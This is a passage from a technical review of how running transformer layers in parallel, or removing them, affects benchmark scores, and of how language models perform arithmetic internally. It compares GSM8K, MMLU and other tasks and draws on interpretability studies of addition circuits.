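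Results from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct suggest that difficulty writing long answers can't by itself explain the collapse in mathematics. IFEval, like GSM8K, requires the model to write freely, but it checks whether the reply follows instructions such as a word limit. With eight pairs, the model's IFEval score fell from 67% to 44%, while its GSM8K score fell from 65% to 3%.

Calvo González and colleagues propose that mathematics relies on small, specialised circuits, and that pairing late layers disrupts these circuits without affecting general language ability. They cite earlier work in which pruning parameters specific to mathematics lowered accuracy by 17%. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) finds that GSM8K accuracy depends strongly on middle and deep layers, and identifies particular attention heads as critical. This account is compatible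 with serial composition, since a small circuit may well run across several layers. But it doesn't depend on serial composition, because a circuit could also be fragile if its layers need a very precise input.

They also write that GSM8K drops severely even with little pairing. This is true of the Qwen3 models but not of Llama 2 7B Chat, which still scored 22.2% with six pairs, down from 23.0%. It scored 19.0% with seven pairs and lost most of that score when two more were added. So at least in Llama 2, a fair number of late layers can run in pairs without making the model much worse at mathematics.

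The strangest result in the table is the last one, where Qwen3 14B scored almost 14 points higher on GSM8K with six pairs than with five. The test has 1,319 problems, so sampling error should be only a point or two. In the Qwen3 runs, the paired stretch always ends at the fourth-to-last layer, so the six-pair model should have the same five pairs plus one more below them. If the five-pair model failed because it had lost a necessary connection, removing another connection should not have helped. The extra pair may have happened to change the stream in a way that later layers could use better, or it may have changed how the model wrote or finished its answers. In either case, some of the loss at five pairs did not come from a broken chain of reasoning.

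Calvo González and colleagues recovered more than half of Qwen3 4B's GSM8K accuracy by fine-tuning the paired layers, which is also relevant to whether the lost connections were necessary.

These Qwen3 results are the closest thing to a modern replication. Nobody seems to have repeated the full set of shuffled, reversed and looped runs on a model from 2025 or 2026.

### Why MMLU falls so far

Four explanations for the MMLU result are worth checking, and the published scores count against two of them.

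MMLU has too few mathematics questions for them to account for the whole loss. Mathematics and statistics make up less than a tenth of the test. Even if Llama 2 had gone from answering all of those questions correctly to guessing, its total would have fallen by about six points, but it fell by more than ten.

The difficulty of MMLU may explain why Llama 2 loses so much on it, but it doesn't explain the results for the other models. Llama 2 starts only 21 points above chance on MMLU, so on many questions it might favor the right answer so slightly that any disturbance would change its choice. Its two benchmarks with the smallest margins over chance, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, also lose the most. Llama 3.2 3B, however, starts 31 points above chance on MMLU and 24 on ARC-Challenge, yet loses more on MMLU. Qwen3 4B with nine pairs also starts with a larger margin on MMLU, but retains 42% on MMLU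 and 58% on ARC-Challenge.

The answer format is a better candidate. Calvo González and colleagues used a standard testing package that, by default, scores MMLU differently from the other benchmarks in the first table. For ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA, it compares the probabilities of the words in each answer. For MMLU, it lists four options labelled A to D and compares the probabilities of the four letters, so the model has to identify the right option and then find its letter. If Canberra is option C, a model could identify it as the capital of Australia and still fail to choose "C".

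Results from Llama 2 7B Chat lend this some support. It is the base model with further training on conversations and instructions, and its initial MMLU score is almost the same. With nine pairs, it retains 80% on MMLU, compared with 49% for the base model. It retains about 85% on HellaSwag, so most of the anomaly disappears. If MMLU questions themselves needed those layers to run in order, the chat model's score should have fallen about as much as the base model's. Training on answering questions in a set format might have made the step from option to letter more robust, although chat training changes many other things too.

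With seven pairs, from layer 14 upwards, the base model still scores 45.3% on MMLU, half a point below normal. Adding an eighth pair lowers the score to 40.8%, and a ninth lowers it to 35.2%. Nearly all of the loss therefore appears when the pairing reaches layers 10 to 13. This counts slightly against the letter explanation, because one would expect the model to look up the letter in later layers, after it has settled on an answer. Perhaps an earlier step, in which the model links each option to its letter, happens around layers 10 to 13. Alternatively, the model may tolerate about seven pairs anywhere before the accumulated errors become serious. Pairing only layers 10 to 13 would distinguish between these explanations.

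The letter explanation would also be easy to test directly by running the paired model on MMLU with the answer text as the options, and on ARC with letters. If the letters are responsible, MMLU scores should recover and ARC scores should get worse. Calvo González and colleagues report neither test, so letter matching is the most plausible of the four explanations but is not established. Whatever the cause, whether a benchmark is known for testing knowledge or reasoning is a poor guide to how much it depends on layer order.

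## Ruling out answer length and scoring as the cause

GSM8K differs from the multiple-choice benchmarks in subject, and it also requires a written solution, which may be a hundred tokens long. If running layers in parallel made a model slightly worse at everything, GSM8K scores could fall the most simply because a long answer gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

### How small errors add up

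Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single wrong token spoils the answer. If the errors are independent, the model solves the problem with probability p^100. Lowering p from 99.9% to 99% then reduces the share of problems solved from 90% to 37%. On a question that takes one token to answer, the same drop in p would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point.

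A small rise in the error rate per token could produce the published losses. Qwen3 4B solved 85% of GSM8K with its layers in sequence and 53.8% when Calvo González and colleagues ran five pairs of layers in parallel. Under the assumptions above, its error rate per token would only have to rise from 0.16% to 0.62% to explain that drop. With nine pairs it solved 3.6%, which corresponds to an error rate of 3.3% per token.

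Chance-corrected retention removes the points a model gets by guessing, but not the effect of answer length. If per-token accuracy fell from 99.9% to 99%, retention would still be about 40% on a 100-token answer and 99% on a one-token answer.

The assumptions probably exaggerate the effect, because many tokens in a solution can change harmlessly. A model that writes "so" instead of "therefore" can still reach the right number. If only ten of the tokens matter, 99% reliability gives a success rate of about 90%. But the calculation also ignores that an early mistake can make later ones more likely. Length could therefore account for the whole loss on GSM8K, but we can't tell from this calculation alone whether it does.

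The right answer also has to beat more alternatives when the model writes its answer than when it picks from a list. Suppose damage to a model lowers the probability of the right answer from 60% to 5%, leaves three wrong options at 1% each, and raises some unrelated word to 10%. The model still gets the multiple-choice question right, but if it has to write its most probable answer, it writes the unrelated word.

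This can matter even when the answer is a single word. When Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, removed one middle layer from Qwen3-8B, the model kept 95.7% of its accuracy on HellaSwag and 96.0% on ARC-Easy, both multiple-choice tests. It kept only 74.9% on LAMBADA, which involves no arithmetic and requires the exact last word of a passage. Garcia's figures aren't corrected for guessing, which slightly inflates the multiple-choice results, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason.

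### Changing only the scoring

Researchers who remove layers to make models smaller have found the same contrast between multiple-choice tests and mathematics. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov and colleagues, 2024), in which models kept over 80% of their accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks after losing 20–25% of their layers. These results did not extend consistently to GSM8K. Perhaps mathematics needs the missing layers and the other tasks don't, or perhaps every task needs them and multiple-choice scoring hides the damage.

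One way to test whether scoring is the cause is to score the same questions in different ways. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* does this with MMLU, removing one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. One scoring method uses the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, another uses those it gives to a continuation of the text, and the third has the model write until it reaches a final answer.

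With the two probability methods, only the first few layers mattered much. With written answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. The researchers take this as a sign that multi-step reasoning needs the model's full depth. But the questions were the same in every case, so the drops could equally come from the extra ways a written answer can fail. The model might not stop, might put its answer where the scoring program can't find it, or might make a mistake while writing out its reasoning. Whatever the cause, findings about which layers are important under one scoring method don't apply to another, and comparing GSM8K with HellaSwag changes both the scoring and the subject.

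The same researchers also held the scoring method fixed by using probabilities to score Llama 3.1 8B on both HellaSwag and MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems. On HellaSwag, removing an early layer lowered the score by up to 30 percentage points, while removing a middle or late layer had almost no effect. On MathQA, removing any one layer lowered the score by no more than about 6 points, but the losses extended into the middle layers.

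So mathematics seems to involve the middle layers more than HellaSwag does, even when the model doesn't generate any text. But the evidence is fairly weak because the MathQA losses are small. MathQA is probably hard for a model of this size, which would leave few points to lose, and a difference of a few points between layers could be noise.

Answer format could also explain one of the paper's more dramatic results. In Qwen3-8B, removing any one of certain attention heads in the last layer, which the researchers call "reasoning heads", lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points. Removing most of the other heads there made little difference. However, the last layer's output goes straight into the choice of the next token, so no later layer can use it. The reasoning heads might carry out the final step of a calculation, but removing them seems at least as likely to disrupt how the model words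 or finishes its solution.

### Other tasks with written answers

TriviaQA is a fairer comparison than HellaSwag because the model writes its answer. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* compares it with GSM8K and with MATH500, a set of 500 problems in seven areas of mathematics. The researchers removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They tested each base model and three versions of it that were trained further: one on instructions, one on a stronger model's answers, and one by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

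Removing the most critical layers lowered accuracy in mathematics by 60–80%. These were mainly layer 23 in Qwen, and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. On TriviaQA, removing the most critical single layer lowered accuracy by only 10–30%. The critical layers were largely the same in the base models and the further-trained versions, and at all five difficulty levels in MATH500. Base models and chat models write their solutions quite differently, so the drops are less likely to come from formatting habits.

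The damaged models also stayed fluent. Qwen without layer 23 correctly worked out that someone who reads 8 pages in 20 minutes reads 0.4 pages a minute. It then divided 120 pages by 0.4 and wrote 2,400 minutes instead of 300. Llama without layer 15 calculated 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96. These examples are hand-picked, but they resemble the error Sun and colleagues show from a parallel run, where the plan is sensible but the arithmetic is wrong.

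Shrestha and colleagues extended the comparison to code and summaries by removing single layers from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Several people worked on both their paper and the earlier one, so the two are not fully independent. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers* gives some outside support, since it also finds a few layers in Qwen3-8B whose removal ruins performance on GSM8K.

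The table combines the results of the two papers. In HumanEval+, the model completes short programs, and in XSUM, it writes a brief summary of a news article.

| Task | What the model writes | What earns a good score | Effect of removing a critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and MATH500 | A worked solution | The right final answer | Accuracy falls by 60–80% |
| HumanEval+ | A program | Code that passes its tests | Sharp falls at certain layers |
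| TriviaQA | A short answer | The right name anywhere in the text | Accuracy falls by 10–30% |
| XSUM | A summary | Similarity to a reference summary | Mostly stable |

TriviaQA and XSUM scores did not collapse when a layer was missing, so the model could still write usable text. This rules out the simplest version of the length explanation, that the model no longer could.

These results don't rule out compounding errors, because the tasks on which performance held up are also scored more leniently. The TriviaQA scoring ignored capital letters, accepted alternative names, and counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in up to 8,000 tokens of text. A summary with one wrong word can still score well, whereas a program with one wrong bracket fails. The collapse on HumanEval+ therefore fits the view that mathematics suffers because its answers have to be exact just as well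 as it fits the view that mathematics and programming both need serial computation.

XSUM isn't always robust, either. Shrestha and colleagues also tested ten versions of Mistral 7B that had lost about a quarter of their layers and then received further training. Nine of them retained a smaller share of their original score on XSUM than on GSM8K, and none retained more than 11% on XSUM. So summarization can be the more fragile task when the damage is larger, and the claim that the model can still write summaries holds better for single layers than for heavy pruning.

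### Repetition and unbalanced brackets

A model that gets stuck repeating itself will fail at mathematics for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues checked for this repetition with two measures based on four-token sequences: the share of sequences that repeat, and Self-BLEU, which rises as pieces of generated text become more similar to one another.

Removing early or late layers often made the text more repetitive. In Qwen, removing layer 2 both increased repetition and lowered task scores. But the text remained largely normal near the layers where Qwen and Llama had their sharpest losses in mathematics and code. In Mistral, removing layer 24 sharply increased repetition without lowering task scores. In the outputs, the model gave a valid answer and then rambled on. Since repetition and lower scores can each occur without the other, repetition can't be the main cause of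 the losses in mathematics.

For code, the researchers could also see why a program failed. They counted unbalanced parentheses, undefined variables and other syntax errors separately. Removing layer 23 from Qwen caused a sharp increase in unbalanced parentheses. In one published example, the model opened a square bracket and closed it with a round one:

`if arr[i] != arr[n - 1 - i):`

Layer 23 is also the layer whose removal hurt Qwen most in mathematics, so its contribution isn't specific to arithmetic. To close a bracket correctly, the model must track which brackets are still open. This could take several dependent steps when brackets are nested, or it could be a simple lookup of the last unclosed bracket. We can't tell from this finding which the model does, but it shows that a layer can be critical for a small, precise operation while the surrounding text stays fluent.

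Some of the loss on code had more to do with scoring. Mistral sometimes wrote malformed markers around its code, which can stop a testing program from extracting the code and cause a correct program to count as wrong.

### A measure that needs no written answer

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* also compares mathematics with TriviaQA without having the models generate any text. The researchers ran a long text of problems and solutions through each model once and recorded the vector at every token after each layer. They then grouped similar vectors at each layer and measured how much the grouping had changed since the first layer.

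They measured this with normalised mutual information. If C is the grouping at the first layer and D the grouping at a later one,

NMI(C, D) = I(C, D) / ((H(C) + H(D))/2).

H(C), the entropy of C, measures how uncertain you are about which group in C a token belongs to. I(C, D), the mutual information, measures how much knowing the token's group in D reduces that uncertainty. The result is 1 when the groupings are identical and 0 when they are independent.

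Suppose the text has four tokens, 3, 7, + and ×, and the first layer groups the numbers together and the operators together. If a later layer does the same, the score is 1. If it groups 3 with + and 7 with ×, the score is 0, because knowing that a token is a number doesn't help you guess its group in the later layer.

For mathematics, the score started high and fell sharply between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama. The layers that mattered most for accuracy lie in the same ranges. For TriviaQA, the score hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the critical layers relate different kinds of tokens to one another, such as numbers and operators, which a model would have to do to solve a problem.

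Answer length can't explain this contrast, because the models only processed text and didn't generate answers. The choice of text might explain it, since each task had only one prompt, with 14 solved problems for mathematics and 20 question-and-answer pairs for TriviaQA. The researchers point out that trivia questions contain fewer kinds of token, so there may have been less to regroup. They describe the analysis as exploratory. A change in grouping also doesn't show whether a layer used the results of the layers just before it, so the result is consistent with the serial account but doesn't test it.

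The researchers also removed attention and the MLP individually from each critical layer. At layer 23 in Qwen and layer 15 in Llama, both contributed to the loss. At layer 18 in Llama, removing attention had little effect, while removing the MLP did about as much damage as removing the whole layer. Because the MLP works on each position separately, the fault at layer 18 is probably not a failure to fetch numbers from earlier in the text.

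### Arithmetic in a single token

The best evidence that answer length isn't the cause comes from a test with one-token answers. Shrestha and colleagues gave the model 200 problems with small numbers, in the form "Question: What is (7 + 5) - 6? Answer:", and looked only at its prediction for the next token. They limited the answers to the digits 0 to 9, so a guess would be right about one time in ten.

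For each layer removed, they recorded how often the model ranked the right digit first and how much the digit's log probability changed. The second measure can reveal damage too small to change the top answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B substantially lowered both. These were roughly the same layers whose removal hurt GSM8K performance.

When an answer is a single token, errors can't compound, and the model can't ramble, lose track of its own solution, or put the answer in the wrong format. Arithmetic itself suffers, at least when a layer is missing, and Shrestha and colleagues conclude that a good part of the loss on GSM8K comes from failed calculations.

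However, to answer "(7 + 5) - 6" in one token, the model may have to find 12 and then subtract 6 without writing the 12 down. On GSM8K, it could write 12 first and start the next step from there. In one respect, the short problem therefore requires more serial work across layers than a step in a long written solution. The model's failure on the short problem could be due to disrupted serial composition, or to the loss of something the missing layer stored that arithmetic needs. Repeating the test with single operations, such as 7 + 5, would help to separate these explanations.

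The problems were also hard for the unmodified Llama model, which got only about 60% of them right, so many of its right answers may have had only a small margin over wrong ones, as with Llama 2 on MMLU. Removing a quarter of the layers cut average accuracy across Llama and two other models to 29%. With 200 problems, the standard error on a score of 60% is about 3.5 points, so sampling error can't explain losses of that size, though it could easily explain small differences between neighbouring layers.

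A comparison with an equally short question that involves no arithmetic is missing. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* comes close to providing one. It tests whether Llama 3.1 8B can match a key to its value in a list of key-value pairs. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, but removing any later layer left it nearly perfect. The middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B therefore seem to matter for short calculations but hardly at all for short lookups.

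Probability scoring can detect losses in the middle of the stack, since the same lookup test showed them at layers 8 and 10 in the older LLaMA 7B. The scoring method alone therefore doesn't explain this result. The two tasks still differ in difficulty, because the model starts near 100% on the lookup and near 60% on the other task. A lookup that the model gets right 60% of the time would be a better comparison.

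### Removing a layer and changing its order

None of the single-layer removal controls can show whether the model needed a layer's position or only its contribution. Removal takes the layer's update out of the stream altogether, while a parallel run keeps it there for later layers to use. This limits how far the arithmetic test and the critical-layer results for GSM8K apply to parallel runs.

Garcia shows that needing a layer can be very different in practice from needing it in its original position. He compared two ways of changing a pair of layers. In a replacement, he copied one layer's weights over the other's, so only one of the original layers remained. In an interchange, he swapped the two layers' positions, and both still ran. He measured the effect with the KL divergence, which is 0 if the model's next-token predictions stay the same and grows as they change.

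He then used each test to choose which layers to remove, assuming that the model can do without one layer of a pair with low divergence.

| Measurement | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest divergence after a replacement | 0.171 | 0.005 |
| Smallest divergence after an interchange | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| Perplexity increase when replacement picks three layers to remove | 48.1% | 39.1% |
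| Perplexity increase when interchange picks three layers to remove | 10.2% | 40.3% |

In Qwen3-8B, the two tests gave very different results. Swapping layers 25 and 26 gave a divergence of 0.056, but overwriting one with the other gave 0.334. Removing the layers chosen by the replacement test also did much more damage than removing those chosen by the swap test. In Llama 3.1 8B, removal did about the same damage whichever test chose the layers, even though swapping gave the lower divergence for every neighbouring pair. Sun and colleagues found the same contrast on a larger scale, since copying the central layer was disastrous but reordering the layers was not.

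A layer can therefore be indispensable even if it doesn't have to run before or after a particular neighbour. Layer 23 in Qwen2.5 7B might be such a layer. Removing it ruins GSM8K performance, but that alone gives us little reason to expect the same result from running it in parallel with layer 22.

Even a test of order isn't quite a test of parallel running. The difference between running neighbouring layers f_1 and f_2 in their normal order and in the opposite order is

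[f_2(h + f_1(h)) − f_2(h)] − [f_1(h + f_2(h)) − f_1(h)].

The first bracket is the term lost when the layers run in parallel, and the second is the corresponding term with the layers swapped. If the two brackets are equal, swapping the layers doesn't change the output, however large the brackets are. For example, if the stream is a single number and each layer adds half of its input, the pair turns 1 into 2.25 when run in sequence, in either order. In parallel, it turns 1 into only 2.

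Garcia argues that a low interchange divergence implies a small lost term, but this example shows that it doesn't always. He says his link between interchange and safe removal rests on experiments rather than proof. The experiments, from a single-author preprint, mostly measure perplexity on Wikipedia text, so we can't tell from them whether the two tests' results would differ in the same way on arithmetic.

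### Controls on parallel runs

Some of these controls exist for parallel runs. Sun and colleagues corrected for guessing, and LAMBADA performance declined only gradually in their single parallel run, so requiring an exact answer does not seem to be enough to cause a collapse when the answer is short. However, they scored LAMBADA by perplexity, which can rise smoothly even while the model's top choice changes on many passages.

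In their pairwise runs, Calvo González and colleagues also tested IFEval, a second task with written answers, and its score fell much less than GSM8K's. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between summaries and mathematics, because a reply can contain several wrong words and still follow its instructions.

Arithmetic problems with one-token answers would be more informative than GSM8K, where a wrong answer can come from a miscalculation or from a mistake elsewhere in the solution. Running the 200 short problems on a model that runs its layers in parallel pairs and adds each layer's update in full would take little compute. To control for difficulty, the same run should include factual questions with one-token answers that the unmodified model gets right as often as it does the arithmetic problems.

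If the model did equally well on the arithmetic and factual questions while its GSM8K score collapsed, compounding errors would become the leading explanation. If only the arithmetic failed, answer length and scoring could not explain that failure, and the cause would have to lie in how the model calculates within a single pass.

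## Finding the step at which arithmetic fails

A model could go wrong at several points in a calculation, from reading the numbers to choosing the digits of the result. Sun and colleagues print one wrong answer from a parallel run in full, which gives a first idea of which step fails.

### Two wrong answers

The problem is to find how much Mishka spent on three sets of clothes, with shorts at $16.50, pants at $22.50 and shoes at $42. Llama 2 7B normally gets this right. In the parallel run, it set up the right calculations but got every result wrong.

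| Calculation | Right result | Parallel run | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.50 × 3 | 49.50 | 50.50 | +2% |
| 22.50 × 3 | 67.50 | 70.50 | +4% |
| 42 × 3 | 126 | 142 | +13% |
| 50.50 + 70.50 + 142 | 263 | 192.50 | −27% |

The wrong total equals 50.50 + 142, as if the model had left out the pants. Judging by how Sun and colleagues number their blocks, this run probably had only three of the 32 layers in parallel.

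Shrestha and colleagues print a similar answer from a pruned model, without saying which model or what they had removed. In the problem, Gary has 32 chickens that each lay 6 eggs a day. The model wrote that 32 × 6 is 364, when it is 192. It then multiplied 364 by 7 to get the weekly total and wrote 2,448 instead of 2,548. This second mistake is a single digit that is off by one, which is what a mishandled carry would produce.

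Both models planned the solution correctly and then failed to calculate it, so damage to a model's layers can impair calculation without impairing planning. We can't tell from these examples how often that happens, because researchers pick examples that are clear. Even the undamaged chat version of Llama 2 7B solves only 23% of GSM8K, so some errors may not come from the damage. The clothing example also comes from an averaged run, so the cause could be weak updates, lost layer order, or both.

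A count of errors could easily replace the examples. In the clothing example, the model put its calculations in double angle brackets, as GSM8K's reference solutions do. A program could compare the expressions with those in the reference solution and check the results. If a parallel model mostly wrote the right expressions but the wrong results, calculation would be the main problem.

### How a model adds two numbers

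Much of what researchers know about arithmetic inside language models comes from activation patching. They run a model on one problem and save the output of one component, such as the MLP in layer 20. They then run the model on a second problem, substitute the saved output, and measure how far the answer shifts towards the answer to the first problem. A large shift means the component carries information the answer depends on.

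Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used this method mainly on GPT-J, a 28-layer open model from 2021, with questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" The first layer's MLP had a large effect at the positions of the two numbers. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, the largest effects came from attention in layers 11 to 18 and from the MLPs around layer 20.

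To find out whether those late MLPs carry the numbers or the result, the researchers swapped outputs between problems with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Such a swap should have an effect if a component carries the numbers, but none if it carries only the result. MLPs in the second half of the stack, at the last position, accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLPs on a logarithmic scale when the results differed, but 4.4% when the results were the same. The attention layers with the largest effects were much the same in both cases. Attention therefore seems to bring the numbers to the last position, where the late MLPs then produce the result.

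The same MLPs accounted for 8.7% of the effect when the model only had to repeat a number from the question, and for 4.2% on factual questions, such as which country Paris is the capital of. For facts, the largest effects came from early layers at the position of the subject. Experiments that run layers in parallel usually leave the first few layers unchanged, so factual recall may hold up partly because one of its main steps finishes before the parallel layers begin. Some of the difference between tasks may therefore not depend on the order of the middle layers.

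In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual attention heads and neurons, the units of an MLP. In Llama 3 8B, six attention heads and the MLPs were enough to account for 97% of the model's performance on addition. One head in layer 15 copies the second number to the last position, and one in layer 16 copies the first. Blocking earlier attention into the positions these heads copy from made no difference, so each head passes on only what the model has computed from a single token.

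The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the residual stream. This worked only at the last position, from layer 16 onwards. From that layer on, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce the right answers.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of those neurons to simple rules, which they call heuristics. One neuron is active when a subtraction's result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to results with a particular last digit or a particular remainder after division. Each neuron supports many possible answers, and the right answer scores highest because more neurons support it. This is very close to accumulated lookup, even though arithmetic seemed the most likely place to find serial composition.

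Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a neater mechanism in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that these models represent a number as a position on a line together with positions on four dials, which complete a full turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. A number a then corresponds to the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

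A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the whole code is called a generalized helix. In a test on GPT-J, patching in only the fitted helix instead of the full vector for a number raised the right answer's score by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the full vector. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09.

To add two numbers, the model turns each dial by the sum of the two numbers' angles. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. The two accounts differ over whether to call this an algorithm, but they are compatible, because a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could well be detecting a position on the dial with a period of 10.

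Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. They used circuit tracing, which Anthropic describes as a method for finding interpretable features inside a model and linking them into circuits. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, summarise the result for addition as two complementary mechanisms, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. An online review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that works like an entry in a lookup table, responding to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promoting answers ending in 5.

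### Working through 36 + 59

Put together, these accounts suggest four steps for 36 + 59.

| Step | What happens | What can run side by side | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form number features | 36 gets features such as "ends in 6", and 59 gets features such as "ends in 9" | Both numbers | Nothing |
| Move the numbers | Attention copies both sets of features to the last position | The heads for 36, 59 and the plus sign | The number features |
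| Form partial results | Some neurons respond to a sum in the nineties, others to a sum ending in 5 | Rough size and last digit | Both numbers at the last position |
| Combine | 95 is the only number in the nineties that ends in 5 | The contributions of separate neurons | The partial results |

On the dial with a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which is the position of the digit 5. On the dial with a period of 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. The model could get the whole answer from this dial alone if it read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart. A rough reading is enough when combined with a good reading of the period-10 dial.

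The rough size may be the easier part. If two attention heads write the positions of 36 and 59 along the same line, the residual stream adds them automatically. Turning a dial is harder, because

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Each term multiplies a value from one number by a value from the other. No layer can compute these products until both numbers have reached the same position, and adding separate contributions from 36 and 59 can't replace them.

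Addition therefore runs as a series of steps, each mostly parallel within itself. The steps are few compared with the number of layers, and each spreads over several layers. The accounts differ on how serial the last step is. If neurons raise the scores of answers directly, their contributions add up in the residual stream, so no layer in that step needs another's output. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that later MLPs in GPT-J read a helix built by earlier ones. Nikankin and colleagues also found "indirect" heuristics, neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers and often write features for later layers to use, so their account is partly serial too.

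A second operation makes the chain longer, and older models often get these longer problems wrong. GPT-J answered fewer than 10% of three-number questions correctly, and Pythia 2.8B reached about 40% only after Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned it. On GSM8K, a model can avoid the problem by writing down each result before starting the next operation.

### Where a parallel run could break the chain

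Arithmetic is most vulnerable at the step where attention passes the numbers to the MLPs. Suppose layers 15, 16 and 17 of Llama 3 8B run in parallel. The MLP in layer 15 gets the second number from attention in the same layer but lacks the first. The MLP in layer 16 has the first number but lacks the second, and the MLP in layer 17 may have neither. These three layers would no longer contribute to the right answer, but layers from 18 upwards still receive both numbers and can add them as usual. If the parallel block ran from layer 15 almost to the top, hardly any layers would be left to do the addition.

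Two earlier results from Calvo González and colleagues are consistent with this. Llama 2 7B Chat kept nearly all of its GSM8K accuracy with six pairs of layers in parallel and lost most of it with nine. If they paired the same layers as in the base model, the first six pairs lie in layers 16 and above, and the next three cover layers 10 to 15. GPT-J and Llama 3 8B bring the two numbers together at roughly this depth. However, the base model's MMLU score also falls at this depth, so the damage is not specific to arithmetic. Nine pairs also do more damage than six wherever they are.

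The most critical layers for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B were 15 and 18. In the closely related Llama 3 8B, the second number arrives at layer 15. At layer 18, nearly all of the loss came from removing the MLP, as expected if the numbers have already arrived and the MLP is computing the result. The match is imperfect, because layer 16 carries the first number in Llama 3 8B but was not among the most critical layers in Llama 3.1 8B.

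These circuits are only a rough guide to the clothing and egg problems, where most of the mistakes are in multiplication. Nikankin and colleagues needed 20 attention heads for multiplication, compared with six for addition, and those 20 accounted for only 90% of the model's performance. Several of these heads are in layers 17 to 22, after the MLPs have begun to produce the result, so running layers in parallel may remove more handovers in multiplication than in addition. The helix also explains multiplication less well. When GPT-J multiplied a number by 1.5, patching in the helix raised the right answer's score by 5.16, compared with 7.86 for the full vector.

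Llama 2 also splits numbers into single digits, whereas GPT-J and the Llama 3 models can read and write a number such as 126 as one token. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model with single-digit tokens might work differently. Locating the failure in the clothing example would require tracing a multiplication through Llama 2 while its layers run in parallel, and nobody seems to have done this.

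### The order in which models learn digits

People add from right to left because each column can carry into the next. Experiments with small models give little reason to expect a transformer's serial steps to follow the same order. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers with six layers and about 10 million weights to add four numbers below 1,000, with one token per digit. The models learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, tens and units, even when the training answers were written with the units first. Models with 100 million weights showed the same pattern, as did a pretrained model with a billion weights fine-tuned on the task.

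The researchers' explanation is that the highest digit is the easiest to predict from a single input digit. A number that starts with 9 makes a large total more likely, whatever the other numbers are. A 9 in the units column doesn't help predict the last digit of the total, because the other units digits could be anything. Knowing whether the column carries does help. In a sum of two numbers, if one units digit is 9 and the column doesn't carry, the other must be 0 and the total ends in 9.

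To test whether the lower digits depend on the higher ones, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The models failed to learn the lower digits, and most error rates stayed near the 90% expected from guessing, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. The same happened when the answers were correct but training ignored mistakes in the thousands digit.

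This is the order in which the models learn, and a trained model may compute in a different order. Zhao and colleagues measured only the models' outputs, so their results don't show which layer handles which digit. But the results suggest that the mechanisms for rough size and for the last digit may be less independent than they look. If a trained model still relies on its size estimate to get the lower digits right, damage to that estimate could make them all wrong.

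When the models learned to multiply by a single digit, they learned the units digit early and the other digits from the highest down. This is closer to the split between size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku than to the method taught in schools.

Zhao and colleagues also tested ten open language models on word problems based on GSM8K, adding one to six extra amounts to the final sum. Accuracy fell as the sums got longer, and a common mistake was to leave out an amount or count it twice. The parallel model seems to have made the same mistake with Mishka's pants. Since undamaged models make it too, running layers in parallel may have worsened an existing weakness rather than created a new one.

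### Why a nearly right number is still wrong

An arithmetic answer has to be exact, and most of the evidence for the right answer also supports some of the wrong ones. This could make arithmetic fragile for a reason that has little to do with the order of the layers.

Suppose a model scored each possible answer n to 36 + 59 by how well it matched 95 on the four dials:

score(n) = the sum of cos(2π(n − 95)/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

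| Possible answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 95 | 4.00 |
| 94 or 96 | 1.12 |
| 85 or 105 | 3.81 |

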